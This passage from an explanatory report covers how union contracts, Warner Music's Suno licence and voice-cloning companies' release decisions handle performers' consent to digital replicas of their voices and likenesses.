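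| What does a producer pay for a replica that it did not create? | Whatever the two sides agree | At least the minimum daily rate, plus any residuals |
| Can a producer license performances for AI training without asking the performer? | No specific rule | Yes, but it must notify the union and discuss the licence on request |

The agreement also closes a loophole in the rules on digital alterations. Producers can use a replica to alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a producer could have rewritten a scene after filming and argued that the replica was following the script. Now a script counts only if the performer received it by the day she last performed the scene.

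The union won least on the issue in the table's last row. An actor can refuse to let a studio make a replica of her, but if the studio sells her scenes as training data, the new clause gives her no veto and entitles the union only to notice and a meeting. The clause covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies that are training a commercial AI system for the public, so it does not apply when a studio trains its own model.

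The most recent vote was in television animation, where actors perform only with their voices. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the new contract adopts the improvements in the live-action deal and keeps the rules written for animation. Members had ratified it by 30 October, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

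#### Video games

Video-game performers struck for almost a year, mainly over AI, before they ratified a contract in July 2025. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's reading of the full text, says that an employer needs the performer's consent for a digital replica in a separate document or a specifically signed rider. The employer must disclose whether the replica will speak freely in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, it cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer.

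Pay depends on how much speech the studio generates, with about ten words counting as one line. If a studio generates 6,000 words in an actor's voice, it owes him for roughly 600 lines. Within 90 days of the game's release, the studio must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the payment, so the actor does not have to find the use himself.

The contract also covers replicas that an employer makes by typing a performer's name into a generative AI system. In most cases the employer must get consent and bargain over them. Game companies have accepted an obligation to the person whose name they type, whereas Suno argues that a name in a prompt is only shorthand for a sound.

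#### Who the contracts cover

Bargaining power explains these terms better than law or principle does. Performers could stop production, and the rules on replicas in film and games followed strikes. The advertising industry agreed to 48 hours' notice for replicas in April 2025 without a strike (DLA Piper, 2025), but by then the film strike had shown what a dispute could cost. Laws in California and New York against vague replica clauses now give some of the same protection to performers who negotiate without a union or a lawyer.

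Most of the employers that signed these contracts are studios, game companies and advertisers, not AI developers. The union has made some direct agreements with AI voice companies, including Replica Studios, but it cannot stop production at a company that does not employ its members. OpenAI's casting flyer for ChatGPT's voices asked for nonunion actors. Lehrman and Sage could rely only on their clients' messages.

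### Warner Music's licence with Suno

Warner Music and the other two big record companies sued Suno in 2024 for copying recordings to train its song generator. Warner settled in November 2025 and gave Suno a licence. The two companies promised artists and songwriters "full control over whether and how" new AI-generated music uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called this an opt-in.

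Ten months later, Suno released version 6 and said it would retire its older models. The opt-in matters most for products built around individual artists, which Suno had not yet released and describes as the next phase.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that Warner had worked out which music to hand over for training, and that rights holders decide how to divide their share of Suno's revenue. An artist can therefore expect a say over songs that imitate her, but her label chooses which of her recordings are used to train the model.

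#### Can a label consent for a performer?

A label usually owns the copyright in the recordings and so can license them, but it can't license the performer's identity unless she has granted it that power. The Beijing court took this view in Yin's case. Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing Suno take it too, but no court has yet ruled on it in their case.

Four big labels, Warner, Sony, Universal and Disney, have already accepted much of this principle in a 2024 contract with SAG-AFTRA. The contract requires a label to get an artist's consent before it releases a recording with a digital replica of her voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) explains that the consent must be in a document separate from the royalty agreement and must normally cover one project at a time. An exception lets high-earning artists give blanket consent when they sell their rights.

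Warner's promise about voices therefore repeats part of what it already owed its singers. The Suno agreement may still go further than the code, which covers recordings that a label releases and may not cover songs that customers generate on Suno. The code expires on 31 December 2026.

#### Who is left out

Music Business Worldwide reported that the musicians who are suing argue the Warner deal protects only participating rights holders and their associated creators. Isbell is not among them. Universal and Sony did not license version 6, and Suno says it did not train the model on their recordings. But Suno carried over technical lessons and knowledge of users' preferences from its earlier models, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Musicians whose work trained those models without permission may therefore have contributed to the licensed one,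 at least indirectly.

Suno does not ask its customers to opt in. By using the service, they grant it a perpetual, irrevocable licence over what they submit and generate, which allows Suno to use the material to improve its models. Suno says it used only data on which of two versions of a song people preferred, but the terms permit much more.

Legal and commercial pressure both led Suno to negotiate. It asked Warner only after Warner had sued, when it needed a licence to settle the case and a catalogue to build on. Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, used commercial pressure. In April 2026 it blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno's models, and in September it signed a deal with Suno under which artists choose whether to join the new products, as Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026) reports. An unsigned singer has little of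 either kind of leverage, because she cannot sue on Warner's scale and Suno loses nothing if she withholds her songs.

### Products that companies held back

Companies have sometimes limited a product because they could not be sure that the people it copied had agreed. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second clip, and gave it only to a small group of partners. The partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit, informed consent and could not let their own customers create voices. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse and noted that it was an election year. It also wrote that any wide release should include a way to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and a list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

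OpenAI held back Voice Engine before any publicised complaint about it, and gave up sales to do so. It later let approved business customers create custom voices, and required a recording of the speaker reading a consent sentence.

OpenAI's own voices fit awkwardly with this principle. Sky was already in ChatGPT when the company proposed the blocked list, and Scarlett Johansson's lawyers wrote to OpenAI less than two months later. A check for resemblance to prominent people might have flagged Sky, although the Arizona State University comparison found that other actresses' voices were at least as similar to Sky as Johansson's was.

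In June 2023, Meta withheld the code and weights of its Voicebox model, citing the risk of misuse. Microsoft addressed consent more specifically in June 2024, when its researchers published VALL-E 2, a model that copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. They had no plans to put it in a product, and wrote that a version for real speakers should include a procedure to ensure that each speaker approves the use of their voice.

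The companies' stated principles are the most natural explanation for these decisions, though concern for their reputations would have favored the same choices, since a fake voice used in a fraud or an election would have embarrassed companies of this size far more than a start-up. Keeping a research model in the laboratory also costs less than withdrawing a popular product.

A company that holds back a cloning tool protects Ilse Brandt as much as a film star. She doesn't have to hire an agent, join a union or know that the tool exists. But the company protects her only from its own tool, and in March 2025, while OpenAI was still limiting Voice Engine, anyone could clone a voice for $5 or less with one of the products Consumer Reports tested.
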